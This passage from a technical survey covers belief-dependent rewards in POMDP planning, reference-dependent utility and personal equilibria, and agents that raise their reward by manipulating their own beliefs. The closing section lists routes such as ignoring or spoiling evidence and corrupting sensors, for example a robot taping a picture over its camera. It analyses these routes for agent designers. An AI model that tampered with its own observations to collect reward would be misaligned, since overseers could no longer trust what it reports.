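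Planners for ordinary POMDPs rely on the shape of the value function. In the coin problem, the value of choosing now is the higher of two straight lines, 0.6 and 2*b*. With more states the lines become flat surfaces, and with more steps there are more of them. *Perseus* (2011), which presents a planning algorithm of that name, explains that this shape is exact for problems with a fixed number of steps and can approximate the value function as closely as desired when the steps never end, so the algorithm only has to store a list of surfaces.

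Araya-López and colleagues prove that if the reward is convex in the agent's belief, the value function is convex too. A planner can then approximate a curved reward with the highest of several tangents, the straight lines that touch the curve from below. The error shrinks as the planner adds tangents, and Araya-López and colleagues bound its effect on the value function.

Their main example is negative entropy. The entropy of a belief is minus the sum of *b*(*s*) × log *b*(*s*) over all states, so a reward of negative entropy is higher when the agent is more certain. With natural logarithms, entropy is measured in nats, and even odds between two states have an entropy of 0.69 nats. The slope of negative entropy grows without limit as a belief approaches certainty, so the simplest error bound doesn't apply, but they prove another that does.

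Approximating a belief-based reward with too few tangents can remove the agent's incentive to gather information. Satsangi and colleagues approximate negative entropy for two states with tangents at probabilities 0.3 and 0.7, which meet at 0.5. Suppose an agent assigns probability 0.9 to one state and receives a report that is 80% accurate. Its probability moves to 0.97 or 0.69, depending on the report. Both values lie on the same tangent as 0.9, so the report adds nothing to the expected reward under the approximation. With exact negative entropy, it adds about 0.07 nats.

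Each tangent amounts to a prediction. In an alternative model, the agent predicts the hidden state at every step, in addition to taking its usual action, and earns an ordinary reward that depends on whether the prediction is right. The two tangents become two predictions, each with a reward of −0.35 if correct and −1.21 if wrong. Satsangi and colleagues prove that the two models give equivalent plans the same value whenever the belief-dependent reward is the highest of a finite set of straight lines or flat surfaces.

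The same idea explains why an agent whose reward is *p*² values tests. Suppose the agent names a number *q* and receives a reward of 2*q* − *q*² if it is able and −*q*² if it is not. Its expected reward is 2*pq* − *q*², which is highest when *q* = *p* and then equals *p*². A reward is called a proper scoring rule if its expected value is highest when a forecaster reports its true probability. A convex reward thus makes an agent value information as if it had one more decision to make. This partly supports the objection that information is always a means to an end. It also suggests a practical way for designers to choose the reward, which is to list the questions that users will want answered and reward correct answers.

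The rewriting fails for concave rewards. At each *p*, the square root of *p* equals the minimum of its tangent lines, so someone other than the agent would have to choose the prediction, picking the one that gives the agent the least reward. In an ordinary decision problem, free information never makes the agent worse off on average, because the agent can ignore it, but a concave reward can lead the agent to refuse free information.

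Convex rewards can also make large problems easier. If an agent can run only a few of many cameras, the number of possible combinations soon becomes too large to search. Satsangi and colleagues instead add one camera at a time, choosing the one that helps most at each step. They can bound the loss from this shortcut under certain conditions, mainly that each extra camera adds less than the one before. These conditions hold at least approximately for negative entropy. On tracking data from a shopping mall, their method nearly matched existing planners with a fraction of the computation.

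### Rewards without the convex shape

Some designers want to reward uncertainty. A system that protects privacy may need to learn some facts while learning little about confidential ones. An agent may also have to act so that an observer cannot infer what it is doing, in which case the reward depends on the observer's beliefs. Convex methods do not apply to such rewards, so researchers have looked for a weaker condition.

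Lipschitz continuity limits how steeply a function can change. If the value function has such a limit, knowing the value of one belief gives upper and lower bounds on the value of nearby beliefs, whichever way the function curves. Fehr, Buffet and colleagues (2018), in *ρ-POMDPs have Lipschitz-Continuous ε-Optimal Value Functions*, proved that a reward with limited steepness gives a value function with limited steepness when the number of steps is fixed. For problems that never end, their result held only for discount factors below 0.5, which excludes most problems of interest. At those discount factors, a reward two steps away counts for less than a quarter of an immediate one.

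*POMDPs with Lipschitz-Continuous Belief-Dependent Rewards Have Lipschitz-Continuous Value Functions* (Molloy, 2026) extends the result to every discount factor below 1. In the planning equation, each future value is multiplied by the probability of the observation that leads to it, and both factors change with the belief. The earlier proof dealt with the two factors separately, which made the limit grow too fast. Molloy scales each future belief by the probability of its observation and lets the value scale with it, so the product becomes a single term. The limit for the value function is then at most the limit for the scaled reward divided by 1 − *γ*. Straight-line approximations to entropy have such a limit, although entropy itself does not.

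Molloy tested the method on a three-by-three grid whose edges wrap around. The agent sees only whether its cell is black or white, and one move in five fails. Over 100 runs of 100 steps, an agent rewarded for certainty about its column guessed the column correctly on an average of 98.8 steps. An agent rewarded for uncertainty was correct on 37.2, close to the 33 expected from guessing at random, and one that moved at random was correct on 83.8. Since random moves usually reveal the column, the agent rewarded for uncertainty had to choose its moves carefully to avoid learning it. The test covers only nine states, and Molloy leaves proofs of convergence and of the quality of the resulting plans to later work.

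### Planning by simulation

For larger problems, planners simulate possible futures from the current belief and concentrate on the promising ones. A standard method, POMCP, follows one sampled state at a time and averages the rewards. This average is correct if the reward is linear in the belief, but calculating a nonlinear reward requires the whole belief, and a belief estimated from a single sampled state looks certain. If the agent is rewarded for certainty, the planner would then waste time on branches that seem informative only because it has barely explored them.

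Thomas and colleagues carry a small group of sampled states through each simulation and add these states to the estimate of every belief the simulation visits. They prove that if the reward is continuous, the resulting values become nearly optimal with enough simulation. The proof does not cover the museum reward, which jumps at its threshold. For a slower version that calculates each belief exactly, the proof requires only that the reward be bounded.

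*Anytime Incremental ρPOMDP Planning in Continuous Spaces* (Benchetrit, Lev-Yehudi and colleagues, 2025) extends the approach to states, actions and observations that vary continuously, such as a robot's position. Common entropy estimates compare every sampled state with every other, so doubling the samples quadruples the computation. The paper's planner updates the old estimate when a sample arrives instead of starting again, which reduces computation by orders of magnitude. The planner is also guaranteed to keep returning to the beliefs in its search tree, so its estimates improve with planning time. It calculates values from the latest reward estimates, because a running average would retain early ones made from too few samples.

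### Entropy, information gain and the price of information

Most applications combine a reward for the task with a reward for information. *Measurement Simplification in ρ-POMDP with Performance Guarantees* (2023) writes the total reward as an expected state-based reward plus a term that depends on the belief, and *No Compromise in Solution Quality* (2023) gives the information term an explicit weight.

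That term may reward low entropy or a fall in entropy, known as information gain. Rewarding low entropy gives the agent reward at every step for what it already knows, so the agent does better by getting information early. Rewarding information gain counts each fall only once. If the hidden state changes, the designer also has to choose the point from which to measure the fall. Suppose an agent can repeatedly toss a coin and then look at it. If the gain is measured from just before the look to just after it, each round of tossing and looking earns 0.69 nats, and the agent can go on forever. If the gain is measured from the end of one round to the end of the next, the rise in entropy from the toss cancels the fall from the look, and the reward is zero. Designers of curiosity rewards for trained AI systems face related choices.

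Designers usually find the weight on information by trial and error. Cooper and Velasquez (2026), in *Expected Free Energy as Belief-Dependent Utility for ρ-POMDPs*, argue that active inference can supply it. Active inference is a theory that treats perception and action as a single process of probabilistic inference, in which an agent chooses the actions with the lowest expected free energy. This quantity has one part for reaching preferred outcomes and one for gaining information. Cooper and Velasquez study problems in which the agent makes as many paid observations as it likes and then commits to an answer. The expected free energy of an observation is

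cost − expected information gain + expected free energy of the best next action.

For a final answer, it is minus the expected reward. Reversing every sign gives the planning equation of a rho-POMDP that rewards information gain with a weight of 1 per nat. The two therefore lead to the same plans when the number of steps is fixed and there is no discounting.

They compared this weight with others in simulations. In the diagnosis task, the agent has to identify one of four conditions. In the bandit task, it inspects four options and picks one. In RockSample, it explores a grid and collects valuable rocks, and in the inspection tasks it looks for faulty components. The table gives success or accuracy, where they report it, then average reward.

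| Task | No information reward | Weight 1 | Larger weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | 89.2%, −2.37 | 97.1%, −1.50 | 99.3%, −3.63 (weight 100) |
| Bandit | 69.6%, 5.65 | 87.3%, 6.27 | 99.8%, 3.78 (weight 100) |
| RockSample, 8 rocks | 11.75 | 19.57 | 20.82 (weight 5) |
| Inspection, 8 components | 73.0%, −17.85 | 87.9%, −20.60 | 94.9%, −22.82 (weight 5) |
| Inspection, 16 components | 78.2%, −46.09 | 86.1%, −45.71 | 91.4%, −43.51 (weight 5) |

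On the first two tasks, a weight of 1 gave the best reward of the three, and a weight of 100 made the agent take far too many observations. But with eight components, the agent scored highest with no information reward. A weight of 5 did better than 1 with eight rocks and with sixteen components, although sampling error could explain the difference in reward with sixteen components. Cooper and Velasquez also generated 100 random problems with two states. A weight of 1 came close to the best available reward in 9% of them when the agent planned one step ahead, 22% at two steps and 32% at three.

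The claim that the weight needs no tuning depends on the units of the reward. In standard active inference, preferences are probabilities over outcomes, so both parts are in nats. Cooper and Velasquez enter task rewards directly, which makes one nat worth one unit of reward, whatever unit the designer uses. In the coin problem, the onlooker's report is worth 10 cents for its effect on the bet and supplies 0.19 nats. The agent will pay up to 29 cents for the report if the designer writes payments in dollars, but only about 10.2 cents if the designer writes them in cents. The equivalence with expected free energy is sound, but the designer still has to decide how much reward a nat is worth.

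Discounting also matters. In the diagnosis task, the success rate of the agent with a weight of 1 was 7.8 percentage points higher than the plain planner's with no discounting, 1.0 point higher at a discount factor of 0.95, and 1.6 points lower at 0.90. Cooper and Velasquez extend the equivalence to agents that move around between observations, provided that neither moving nor observing changes the hidden facts. A CT scan meets this condition, but a biopsy does not, because taking the sample alters the tissue.

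## Planning when the reward depends on what the agent expects itself to do

An agent rewarded for knowing where an object is can plan backward from its last step. Own-plan dependence prevents this because the agent's best choice depends on what it expects, which in turn depends on what it will choose. For example, an agent that dislikes disappointment needs to know what payment it expected before it can work out how good the bet is, but it can't work out what payment to expect until it knows whether it will bet.

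The usual way out is to look for a plan that the agent wants to carry out once it expects to carry it out. Write *U*(*a* | *p*) for the average reward from doing *a* after expecting to do *p*. The plan *p* is a personal equilibrium if

*U*(*p* | *p*) ≥ *U*(*a* | *p*) for every available choice *a*.

The agent's expectation is *p* whether it follows its plan or considers departing from it, so it compares the outcome with *p* in both cases. A personal equilibrium is therefore a fixed point, meaning that *p* is among the best choices for an agent that expects *p*.

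*Utility from anticipation and personal equilibrium* (Kőszegi, 2009) sets out the general theory, which Kőszegi and Rabin had already used in their 2006 model of gains and losses. The theory requires the agent to do what is best given what it expects to do, and requires that expectation to be correct. Kőszegi admits that assuming people predict their own behaviour correctly is strong, but argues that game theorists routinely assume more, because players in their models must also predict other people.

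Battigalli and Dufwenberg call the same condition rational planning. In their version, every action the agent expects to take with positive probability must be a best choice given all its beliefs, including its beliefs about itself. They treat carrying out the plan as a separate requirement of rationality, because having a plan doesn't force the agent to follow it.

### Two plans that each sustain themselves

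As before, staying gives a reward of 0.6, and the bet gives 2 or 0 with equal probability. The disappointment weight is now 2, and every shortfall counts. The table shows the average reward for each combination of plan and action.

| | It stays | It bets |
|---|---|---|
| It planned to stay (expected 0.6) | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| It planned to bet (expected 1) | −0.2 | 0 |

If an agent planned to stay but bets instead, it receives 1 on average before any penalty for falling short of what it expected. Half the time it loses and falls 0.6 short, which reduces its reward by 2 × 0.6 = 1.2. Its average reward is then 1 − 0.5 × 1.2 = 0.4, less than the 0.6 it gets by staying, so it prefers to stay. If the agent planned to bet, it falls 1 short when it loses, so its average reward from betting is 1 − 0.5 × 2 = 0. If it stays instead, it always falls 0.4 short and gets 0.6 − 2 × 0.4 = −0.2, so it prefers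 to bet.

Both plans are personal equilibria, although the agent does much better if it expects to stay. An agent that maximizes ordinary expected utility can also have several best plans, but only when it is indifferent between them. Here the agent strictly prefers to keep whichever plan it has. An agent rewarded for correctly forecasting its own action can also have several personal equilibria.

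Which plans are personal equilibria depends on the weight the agent gives to disappointment. Planning to stay is a personal equilibrium when the weight is at least 4/3, and planning to bet is one when the weight is at most 4. Between these values both plans are equilibria, so knowing the reward formula, the odds and the payments is not enough to predict what the agent will do.

With a weight of 2, there is a third equilibrium, in which the agent expects to bet with probability 0.5. It then expects a payment of 0.8, and both actions are worth 0.2. This equilibrium is unstable because a slight increase in the probability the agent assigns to betting makes betting the better choice, and a slight decrease makes staying better.

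Kőszegi describes a similar pattern in people. Someone who is pessimistic about her life may become lethargic and then prefer not to exercise or study, which fulfils her expectation. If she had been optimistic, she would have had the energy for both.

### When no definite plan works

A small change to the reward can leave the agent with no definite plan that it wants to carry out. Battigalli and Dufwenberg show this by removing the penalty for small shortfalls. An example is a reward of 0.5 for staying, no penalty for shortfalls of up to 0.5, and a weight of 4 on any shortfall beyond that.

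Suppose the agent plans to stay, so it expects the 0.5 that staying gives. If it bets and loses, it falls 0.5 short, and the allowance covers the whole shortfall. The bet is therefore worth its full average of 1, so the agent prefers to bet.

Suppose the agent plans to bet, so it expects 1. If it loses, it gets 1 less than it expected. The allowance covers half of that shortfall, and the remaining 0.5 brings a penalty of 4 × 0.5 = 2. The bet is therefore worth 1 − 0.5 × 2 = 0. If the agent stays, it gets 0.5. The allowance covers the whole shortfall of 0.5, so there is no penalty, and the agent prefers to stay.

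If the agent is certain it will take one action, the other action becomes the better choice. A program that repeatedly assumed it would follow its current plan and then recalculated the best action would switch between the two forever.

A random plan solves the problem. If the agent expects to bet with probability *q*, it expects a payment of 0.5 + 0.5*q*. Staying is always worth 0.5, because its shortfall never exceeds the allowance of 0.5. If the agent bets and loses, its shortfall exceeds the allowance by 0.5*q*, and the penalty is 2*q*. Betting is therefore worth 1 − 0.5 × 2*q* = 1 − *q*. The two actions are equally good when 1 − *q* = 0.5, which gives *q* = 0.5.

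This equilibrium is stable, unlike the earlier one. If the agent expects to bet less than half the time, betting is more attractive than staying, and if it expects to bet more than half the time, the reverse is true. But if it expects to bet exactly half the time, it is indifferent, so the reward itself doesn't make it bet half the time. A designer who wants that behaviour has to give the agent a way to randomise and make it bet with probability one half.

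This example depends on the allowance. Without it, at least one definite plan in the stay-or-bet problem is a personal equilibrium, for any weight and any reward between 0 and 1 for staying.

### Choosing among equilibria, and when expectations adjust

When there are several personal equilibria, Kőszegi and Rabin assume that a person can make any plan she will follow through on, and so picks her favourite. They call this the preferred personal equilibrium, the one with the highest *U*(*p* | *p*). *Expectations-Based Reference Points* (Sarver, 2024) describes personal equilibrium as a constraint on plans and preferred personal equilibrium as the best plan that meets it.

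In Kőszegi's own paper, the agent's earlier self cannot simply choose the expectation it would like, and the expectation has already formed by the time its later self acts. The agent can then be stuck in the worse equilibrium even though it knows a better one exists. The disagreement is about where expectations come from. An agent that searches through its possible plans before it acts can pick the best one it would follow. If its expectation is instead an average of what it received in the past, an agent that has always bet expects 1. With a weight of 2, it keeps betting and gets an average reward of 0.

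A different concept, choice-acclimating personal equilibrium, applies if the agent's expectation changes to match its choice before the outcome arrives. Kőszegi and Rabin introduced it in *Reference-Dependent Risk Attitudes*, which extended their model to decisions with delayed consequences. The agent picks the available choice *p* with the highest *U*(*p* | *p*). It doesn't have to check whether it would depart from its plan, because a different choice would bring a different expectation.

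The table applies the three concepts to the bet, with the average reward in parentheses. The agent may randomise.

| Setting | Personal equilibria | Preferred personal equilibrium | Choice-acclimating equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staying pays 0.6, weight 1, no allowance | Bet (0.5) | Bet (0.5) | Stay (0.6) |
| Staying pays 0.6, weight 2, no allowance | Stay (0.6); bet (0); bet half the time (0.2) | Stay (0.6) | Stay (0.6) |
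| Staying pays 0.5, weight 4, allowance 0.5 | Bet half the time (0.5) | Bet half the time (0.5) | Bet a quarter of the time (0.5625) |

In the top row, an agent that expected to stay would get 0.7 by betting, so it cannot plan to stay. In the bottom row, an agent that can commit to a plan gains by betting occasionally, since a low chance of betting barely raises its expectation. Without commitment, it could not keep to that plan, because an agent that expects to bet a quarter of the time gets 0.75 by betting and 0.5 by staying. If it can commit only to a definite action, it stays.

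Which equilibrium concept to use depends on the time between the choice and the outcome. *Never Say Never* (2022), which studies auctions with loss-averse buyers, states that when people decide shortly before the outcome, their past expectations fix the reference point, so a bidder who departs from her planned bid keeps the expectation she had. Personal equilibrium fits this case, or preferred personal equilibrium if the bidder can also choose her plan beforehand. Choice-acclimating equilibrium suits someone who commits early, such as a traveller who buys a non-refundable ticket months before the trip and is used to the idea by the time she leaves.

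In a program, the same distinction depends on when the code records the expected payment. If the code stores it before the agent acts, the agent faces the personal-equilibrium problem. If the code recalculates it after the action but before the result, the agent faces the choice-acclimating problem. As the top row shows, the agent could bet in one version and stay in the other even if both use the same formula for disappointment.

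The agent's expectations also depend on when it starts to think about the decision. Kőszegi and Rabin point out that a shopper who has been considering shoes for weeks has expectations that reflect every price she thought possible. If she first thinks of buying when she sees the shoes in a shop, her expectations reflect only the price on the label.

The concepts can also lead to different choices when an agent is offered a free chance of winning money. Sarver shows that a choice-acclimating agent may turn one down if losses weigh more than twice as much as gains. For example, suppose an agent is offered a free 10% chance of $100 and puts a weight of 1 on gains and 3 on losses. Under Kőszegi and Rabin's method, it compares each outcome with every outcome it expected. The average payment is $10. The comparisons add 0.1 × 0.9 × 100 = 9 for gains and subtract three times as much for losses, so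 the chance is worth 10 + 9 − 27 = −8. An agent that can commit itself refuses it and gets 0.

If the agent decides just before the draw, it takes the chance whether it expected to or not. If it expected nothing, taking the chance gives it 20 on average, because any surprise would be pleasant. If it expected to take the chance, accepting gives it −8 and refusing gives it −30. Accepting is therefore the only personal equilibrium, but the agent would have been better off if nobody had made the offer.

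Choice-acclimating behaviour can be hard to recognise from an agent's choices alone. Masatlioglu and Raymond (2016), in *A Behavioral Analysis of Stochastic Reference Dependence*, prove that when gains and losses have constant weights and the agent never refuses a dominating option, its preferences are exactly those that fit two older theories at once. One of them, rank-dependent utility, gives each outcome a fixed value but distorts the probabilities according to how the outcomes rank. For example, an agent with weights of 1 on gains and 2 on losses values our bet at 0.5 when the odds are even. An agent that felt no gains or losses but put a weight of 3/4 on losing would value it the same.

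### Willingness to pay depends on expecting to buy

Kőszegi and Rabin mainly apply their model to a shopper deciding whether to buy a pair of shoes. Suppose the shoes are worth $60 to her, and she gives gains a weight of 1 and losses a weight of 2. As in their general formula, she counts gains and losses in shoes separately from those in money.

If she expected to buy nothing, a purchase at price *P* gives her 60 − *P* in ordinary value, plus a gain of 60 in shoes and a loss of 2*P* in money. The total is 120 − 3*P*, so she buys only below $40. If she expected to buy at price *P*, the purchase brings no gain or loss and is worth 60 − *P*. Leaving without the shoes brings a loss of 120 in shoes and a gain of *P* in money, for a total of *P* − 120. She therefore buys at any price up to $90.

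At any known price between $40 and $90, buying and not buying are both personal equilibria. In her preferred equilibrium, she buys when the price is below $60, as would a shopper who doesn't feel gains or losses. Kőszegi and Rabin prove this more generally for gains and losses with constant weights. If a person knows her options in advance and each has a guaranteed outcome, loss aversion doesn't affect her preferred personal equilibrium.

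Loss aversion matters again once the price is uncertain. Suppose she expects the shoes to be free with probability *q*, and otherwise too expensive to buy. She then finds a price in between, which she had thought too unlikely to affect her expectations. The most she will pay is 40 + 20*q* dollars, which ranges from about $40 if she had almost no hope of getting the shoes to about $60 if she was nearly sure. Her taste for shoes hasn't changed, but the more she expected to own them, the more it hurts to go without. Kőszegi and Rabin call this the attachment effect.

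A comparison effect works in the other direction. If she was sure she would buy at a low price *L* and the price unexpectedly rises, she will pay at most 60 + *L*/3 dollars. She will pay up to $70 if she expected a price of $30, but only up to $65 if she expected $15, because the increase feels like a larger loss. A lower expected price therefore reduces what she will pay, contrary to the usual law of demand.

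Kőszegi and Rabin connect both effects to a trick used by some car dealers, who promise a very low price and raise it once the customer has got used to the idea of owning the car. The customer's attachment to the car makes a sale more likely, but if the real price is too far above the promised one, the customer compares the two and decides not to buy.

### Why the agent departs from its best plan

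In the earlier bet with a weight of 1, the agent would most like, before it forms an expectation, to expect to stay and then stay, for a reward of 0.6. But once it expects 0.6, betting is worth 1 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.7. An agent that foresees this cannot expect to stay, so it expects to bet and gets 0.5.

These preferences are inconsistent over time even though the reward formula never changes. When the agent plans, it accounts for the fact that a plan to bet will raise the reference point, but it ignores this effect when it chooses because the reference point is already fixed. Kőszegi proves that such inconsistency can arise even if the agent has identical preferences at both times. His example is a dieter who wishes she would show perfect self-control but would splurge a little if she expected to show it.

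An agent in this position gains from losing options. It would give up as much as 0.1 in reward to have the bet removed, because it would then get 0.6 from staying instead of 0.5 from betting. Sarver makes the same point about the shopper, who may prefer to stay at home if the shop might raise its prices.

Unchosen options can also change which of the others the agent picks. Freeman (2013), in *Revealed Preference Foundations of Expectations-Based Reference-Dependence*, gives an example with three lotteries and an agent called Larry, whose weights are 1 on gains and 3 on losses:

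- P pays $1,000 for certain;
- Q pays $2,900 or nothing, at even odds;
- R pays nothing half the time, and $2,000 or $4,100 a quarter of the time each.

| | He chooses P | He chooses Q | He chooses R |
|---|---|---|---|
| He expected P | 1,000 | 900 | 1,050 |
| He expected Q | −1,350 | 0 | −75 |
| He expected R | −1,575 | −450 | −262.5 |

If only P and Q are available, he could carry out either plan, and he prefers P, which is worth 1,000. If R is also available, he can no longer plan on P, because someone who expected $1,000 would switch to R for 1,050. That leaves Q, worth 0, and R, worth −262.5, so he picks Q. Adding R makes him switch from P to Q, although he never takes R.

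Larry's choices between pairs also form a cycle, since he picks P over Q, Q over R, and R over P. No single ranking of the lotteries fits these choices, even though he uses the same formula every time. Freeman shows that preferred personal equilibrium still rules out many patterns of choice, so observers can test it without seeing expectations. Personal equilibrium alone rules out far fewer patterns.

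Over longer periods, the agent has to form a plan that it will want to follow at every stage. In *Reference-Dependent Consumption Plans*, Kőszegi and Rabin (2008) study a person who divides her money between today and tomorrow and who feels gains and losses when her expectations change. Suppose she planned to spend the same amount on both days, which is the best plan if she can commit herself to it. Spending an extra dollar today gives her a pleasant surprise now, but it is also bad news about tomorrow, and losses have a weight of 2 while gains have a weight of 1. If news about tomorrow matters less than half as much to her as a surprise today, she spends the extra dollar, so she can't credibly plan to divide the money equally and she overspends today.

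Uncertainty about her wealth makes her more prone to overspend. With a definite plan, she counts every dollar taken from tomorrow's spending as a loss, which discourages her from spending it today. If she already expects that her spending could be higher or lower, the loss from changing the plan outweighs the gain by less. Kőszegi and Rabin find cases where she overspends whatever her wealth turns out to be, even though she would have kept to the best plan if she had known her wealth in advance.

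### Why backward induction fails, and what replaces it

Backward induction plans from the last choice to the first, so the planner must value the last actions without knowing the rest of the plan. It can't do this when the reward depends on what the agent expects itself to do.

With the disappointment formula, a planner can avoid this problem by guessing the expected payment *E* and treating it as a constant. The reward is then an ordinary one, so backward induction works. The planner then calculates the average payment under the resulting plan and keeps the guess if it matches that average.

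With the weight of 2 and a sure payment of 0.6, if the guess is 0.6, the agent stays and its average payment is 0.6, so the guess is correct. If the guess is 1, the agent bets and its average payment is 1, so that guess is also correct. If the guess is 0.9, betting is worth 0.1 and staying is worth 0, so the agent bets. Its average payment is then 1, not 0.9, so the planner rejects the guess. If the guess is 0.8, the agent is indifferent, and the guess is correct if the agent bets half the time.

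A planner that stops at its first match may return the bet, with a reward of 0, when staying would give 0.6. To find the preferred personal equilibrium, it must find every match and compare them. The search is much larger in Kőszegi and Rabin's model, where the planner must guess a probability for every outcome of every good instead of one number. If the agent also revises its reference point during the task, the planner must check that the agent would want to continue with the plan after each thing it might learn.

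### When a personal equilibrium exists

Searching for a match is useful only if one exists. This is rarely a problem for choice-acclimating equilibrium, because an agent with a finite list of options can always find the one with the highest value. Personal equilibrium is harder because the plan with the highest value may be one that the agent would abandon.

Kőszegi proves that a personal equilibrium exists if the agent's utility is continuous and every set of options it might face is closed, bounded and convex. Convex here means that the agent can also choose any random mixture of its options. The bet with the allowance shows why mixtures help. As the expected chance of betting rises from 0 to 1, the advantage of betting over staying falls smoothly from 0.5 to −0.5. At some chance in between, the two are equally good, so betting with that chance is an equilibrium. If the agent could choose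 only between never betting and always betting, it would have no equilibrium, because it would prefer to bet when it expected to stay and prefer to stay when it expected to bet. Kőszegi and Rabin add that a preferred personal equilibrium also exists under the same conditions.

Financial markets are a harder case because an investor trades many times and must plan how much to hold after every possible history of prices. Guasoni and Meireles-Rodrigues (2023) studied an investor in a complete market, one where she can buy any pattern of payoffs. Most real markets are incomplete because some risks cannot be traded away.

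Carassus and Rásonyi (2025) prove in *On the existence of personal equilibria* that personal equilibria and preferred personal equilibria exist in a model of incomplete markets with any finite number of trading dates. The investor holds a risky asset and a bank account that pays no interest. She compares the utility of her final wealth with that of an independent copy of her planned wealth, which has the same probabilities but does not move with the market. This is Kőszegi and Rabin's comparison of each outcome with everything the person expected.

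The proof depends on several conditions:

- Independent, bounded shocks drive the price, and the price changes are bounded and vary continuously with the shocks.
- At every date, whatever has happened before, the price has at least some fixed chance of rising by a minimum amount and some fixed chance of falling by one.
- The investor's utility for wealth is smooth, has an upper limit, and rises by less with each extra dollar.
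- Her gain-loss function is smooth as well. It is a straight line for losses, and for gains it flattens toward an upper limit.

Carassus and Rásonyi use these conditions to show that the investor's best holdings vary continuously with past shocks. They can then apply Schauder's fixed-point theorem, under which a continuous map from a suitable set of functions into itself must leave at least one function unchanged. Here, that function is a trading plan that is the investor's best response to expecting to follow it.

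The smoothness condition excludes the kind of loss aversion used in most applications, including the shopping example. There, the gain-loss function has a kink at zero, so even the smallest loss weighs more than an equal gain. A smooth function has the same slope on both sides of zero, so losses noticeably outweigh equal gains only when the amounts are larger. Carassus and Rásonyi leave kinked functions to future research. They also note that personal equilibria need not be unique, and they do not know whether preferred personal equilibria are unique.

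A designer who doesn't need the reward to depend on the agent's plan can avoid these questions by getting the reference point from somewhere else. *A Theory of Reference-Dependent Utility* (2026) derives it directly from preference maximisation, without requiring expectations to match a plan. A simpler method is to make the reference point a constant. If the constant is 0.6 and the weight is 2, staying is worth 0.6 and betting is worth 0.4 whatever the agent expected, so the agent stays. The reward is then an ordinary function of the payment and backward induction works, but an agent that had counted on winning loses no more reward than one that had never meant to bet.

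## When the agent gains by changing its own beliefs

An agent whose reward depends on its beliefs may earn more reward by changing those beliefs than by changing anything else. It can do this without reasoning incorrectly, by choosing not to look at a result. It can also abandon evidence altogether, as a robot would by taping a picture over its own camera. The table orders the methods by how far they depart from honest updating.

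| Route | What the agent must be able to do | Which rewards pay for it |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing what evidence to meet | Decide whether to look before it knows the result | Terms that curve with belief: concave ones pay for ignorance, convex ones for evidence |
| Spoiling evidence | Make a result depend less on the thing it measures | Concave terms, such as ego utility with a square-root shape |
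| Forgetting | Lose or ignore evidence after seeing it | Any term that rises or falls with a belief, even in a straight line |
| Adopting a convenient prior | Start from a belief that evidence did not produce | The same terms: anticipation pays for optimism, disappointment for pessimism |
| Corrupting sensors or stored beliefs | Alter the camera, the record or the program that holds the belief | Any reward calculated from observations or stored beliefs |

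If an agent's reward is a linear function of its beliefs, the agent gains nothing on average by choosing or spoiling evidence. Linearity no longer prevents such gains if the agent can discard results it has already seen or choose its starting beliefs.

### Choosing what evidence to meet

A concave reward is one reason to avoid a test, but an agent can have another even if its reward contains no belief term. Bénabou and Tirole's *Self-Confidence and Personal Motivation* (2002) studies people who give extra weight to what happens now. Such a person plans to work hard tomorrow, then puts it off when tomorrow comes. Confidence helps her because she is more likely to start if she expects to succeed.

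Suppose an agent's ability is her chance of succeeding at a project that takes effort worth 0.3 and pays 1 if it succeeds. When the time comes to work, she counts the later payment at only 0.6 of its value, so she starts only if she puts her chance above 0.5. The day before, the effort and the payment both lie in the future, so she discounts them equally and thinks the project worthwhile at any chance above 0.3. If she learns that her ability is 0.4, she will not start the project, even though the day before she wanted herself to do it.

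The table shows what the project is worth to her, seen from the day before, with and without a test that reveals her ability.

| Her possible abilities (equally likely) | No test | Test |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 or 0.8 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| 0.2 or 1 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| 0.2 or 0.7 | 0 | 0.20 |

In the top row, not knowing her ability keeps her working. In the middle row, her average ability is the same, but the test is worth taking because it stops her from wasting effort if her ability is only 0.2. In the bottom row, she starts out too discouraged to work, so only good news can get her to work. Bénabou and Tirole also prove that if one person refuses information to protect her confidence, anyone who is initially more confident will refuse it too, because they have more to lose.

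They give two further reasons for wanting a high opinion of oneself. People may enjoy it, and believing in their own ability may help them convince others. Only the first reason makes a person's reward depend directly on her own belief. Seeing an agent avoid information therefore isn't enough to conclude that its reward depends on beliefs.

### Spoiling evidence

An agent that can't avoid a test of its ability may still be able to make the result less informative. Psychologists call this self-handicapping. People do it by drinking before a task, preparing badly, or choosing a goal so ambitious that they are almost sure to fail. Battigalli and Dufwenberg describe a result by Rachel Mannahan (2019), who showed that a person with concave ego utility may go without sleep before an exam because she would rather do badly than risk finding out that her ability is low.

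Suppose the exam is the earlier test of ability, which is right four times out of five, and the student's ego utility is again the square root of her estimate. If she sleeps, failing lowers that estimate from 0.5 to 0.2. Suppose that if she stays up, she passes one time in five if she is able and never if she is not. Failing would then lower her estimate only to 0.44, and passing would prove that she is able. Staying up raises her average ego utility from 0.67 to 0.70 but lowers her chance of passing from 0.5 to 0.1. She stays up if passing is worth less than about 0.07 to her.

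The student reasons correctly. Because she knows she did not sleep and allows for it, she learns little from failing. A designer therefore can't prevent self-handicapping by making an agent better at interpreting evidence.

The person with the unfinished project may also handicap herself. In the top row of the table, the test lowers her future value by 0.05. Since she weights future value by 0.6, she will give up as much as 0.03 today to make the test uninformative. Bénabou and Tirole show that people with a stronger bias toward the present are more likely to do this. The effect of confidence is harder to predict, because confident people have more to lose from bad news but are also less likely to get it. When handicapping requires only a small sacrifice, the larger potential loss matters more, and more confident people handicap themselves more.

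Earlier researchers often attributed self-handicapping to personality, according to Harvard Gazette's *Cracking the code of why, when some choose to self-handicap* (2025). In these models, self-handicapping follows from the reward and from what the result would reveal. *A signaling theory of self-handicapping*, by Yang Xiang and her co-authors, deals with people who want to look competent to others. In that theory, self-handicapping is less effective when the observer also considers why the person chose the handicap.

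### Forgetting

Bénabou and Tirole next suppose that a person has already received the bad news and can influence whether she remembers it. She might dwell on praise, avoid people who remind her of a failure, or look for reasons to think a critic has poor judgement. In the model, she can lose memories but not invent them. She also knows that her memory is selective, so when she recalls no bad news, she asks herself whether there was none or whether she has forgotten it.

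Let *q* be the probability that no bad news arrived, and *λ* the probability that she remembers bad news if it did. When she recalls none, Bayes' rule gives the probability that there really was none:

*r* = *q* / [*q* + (1 − *q*)(1 − *λ*)].

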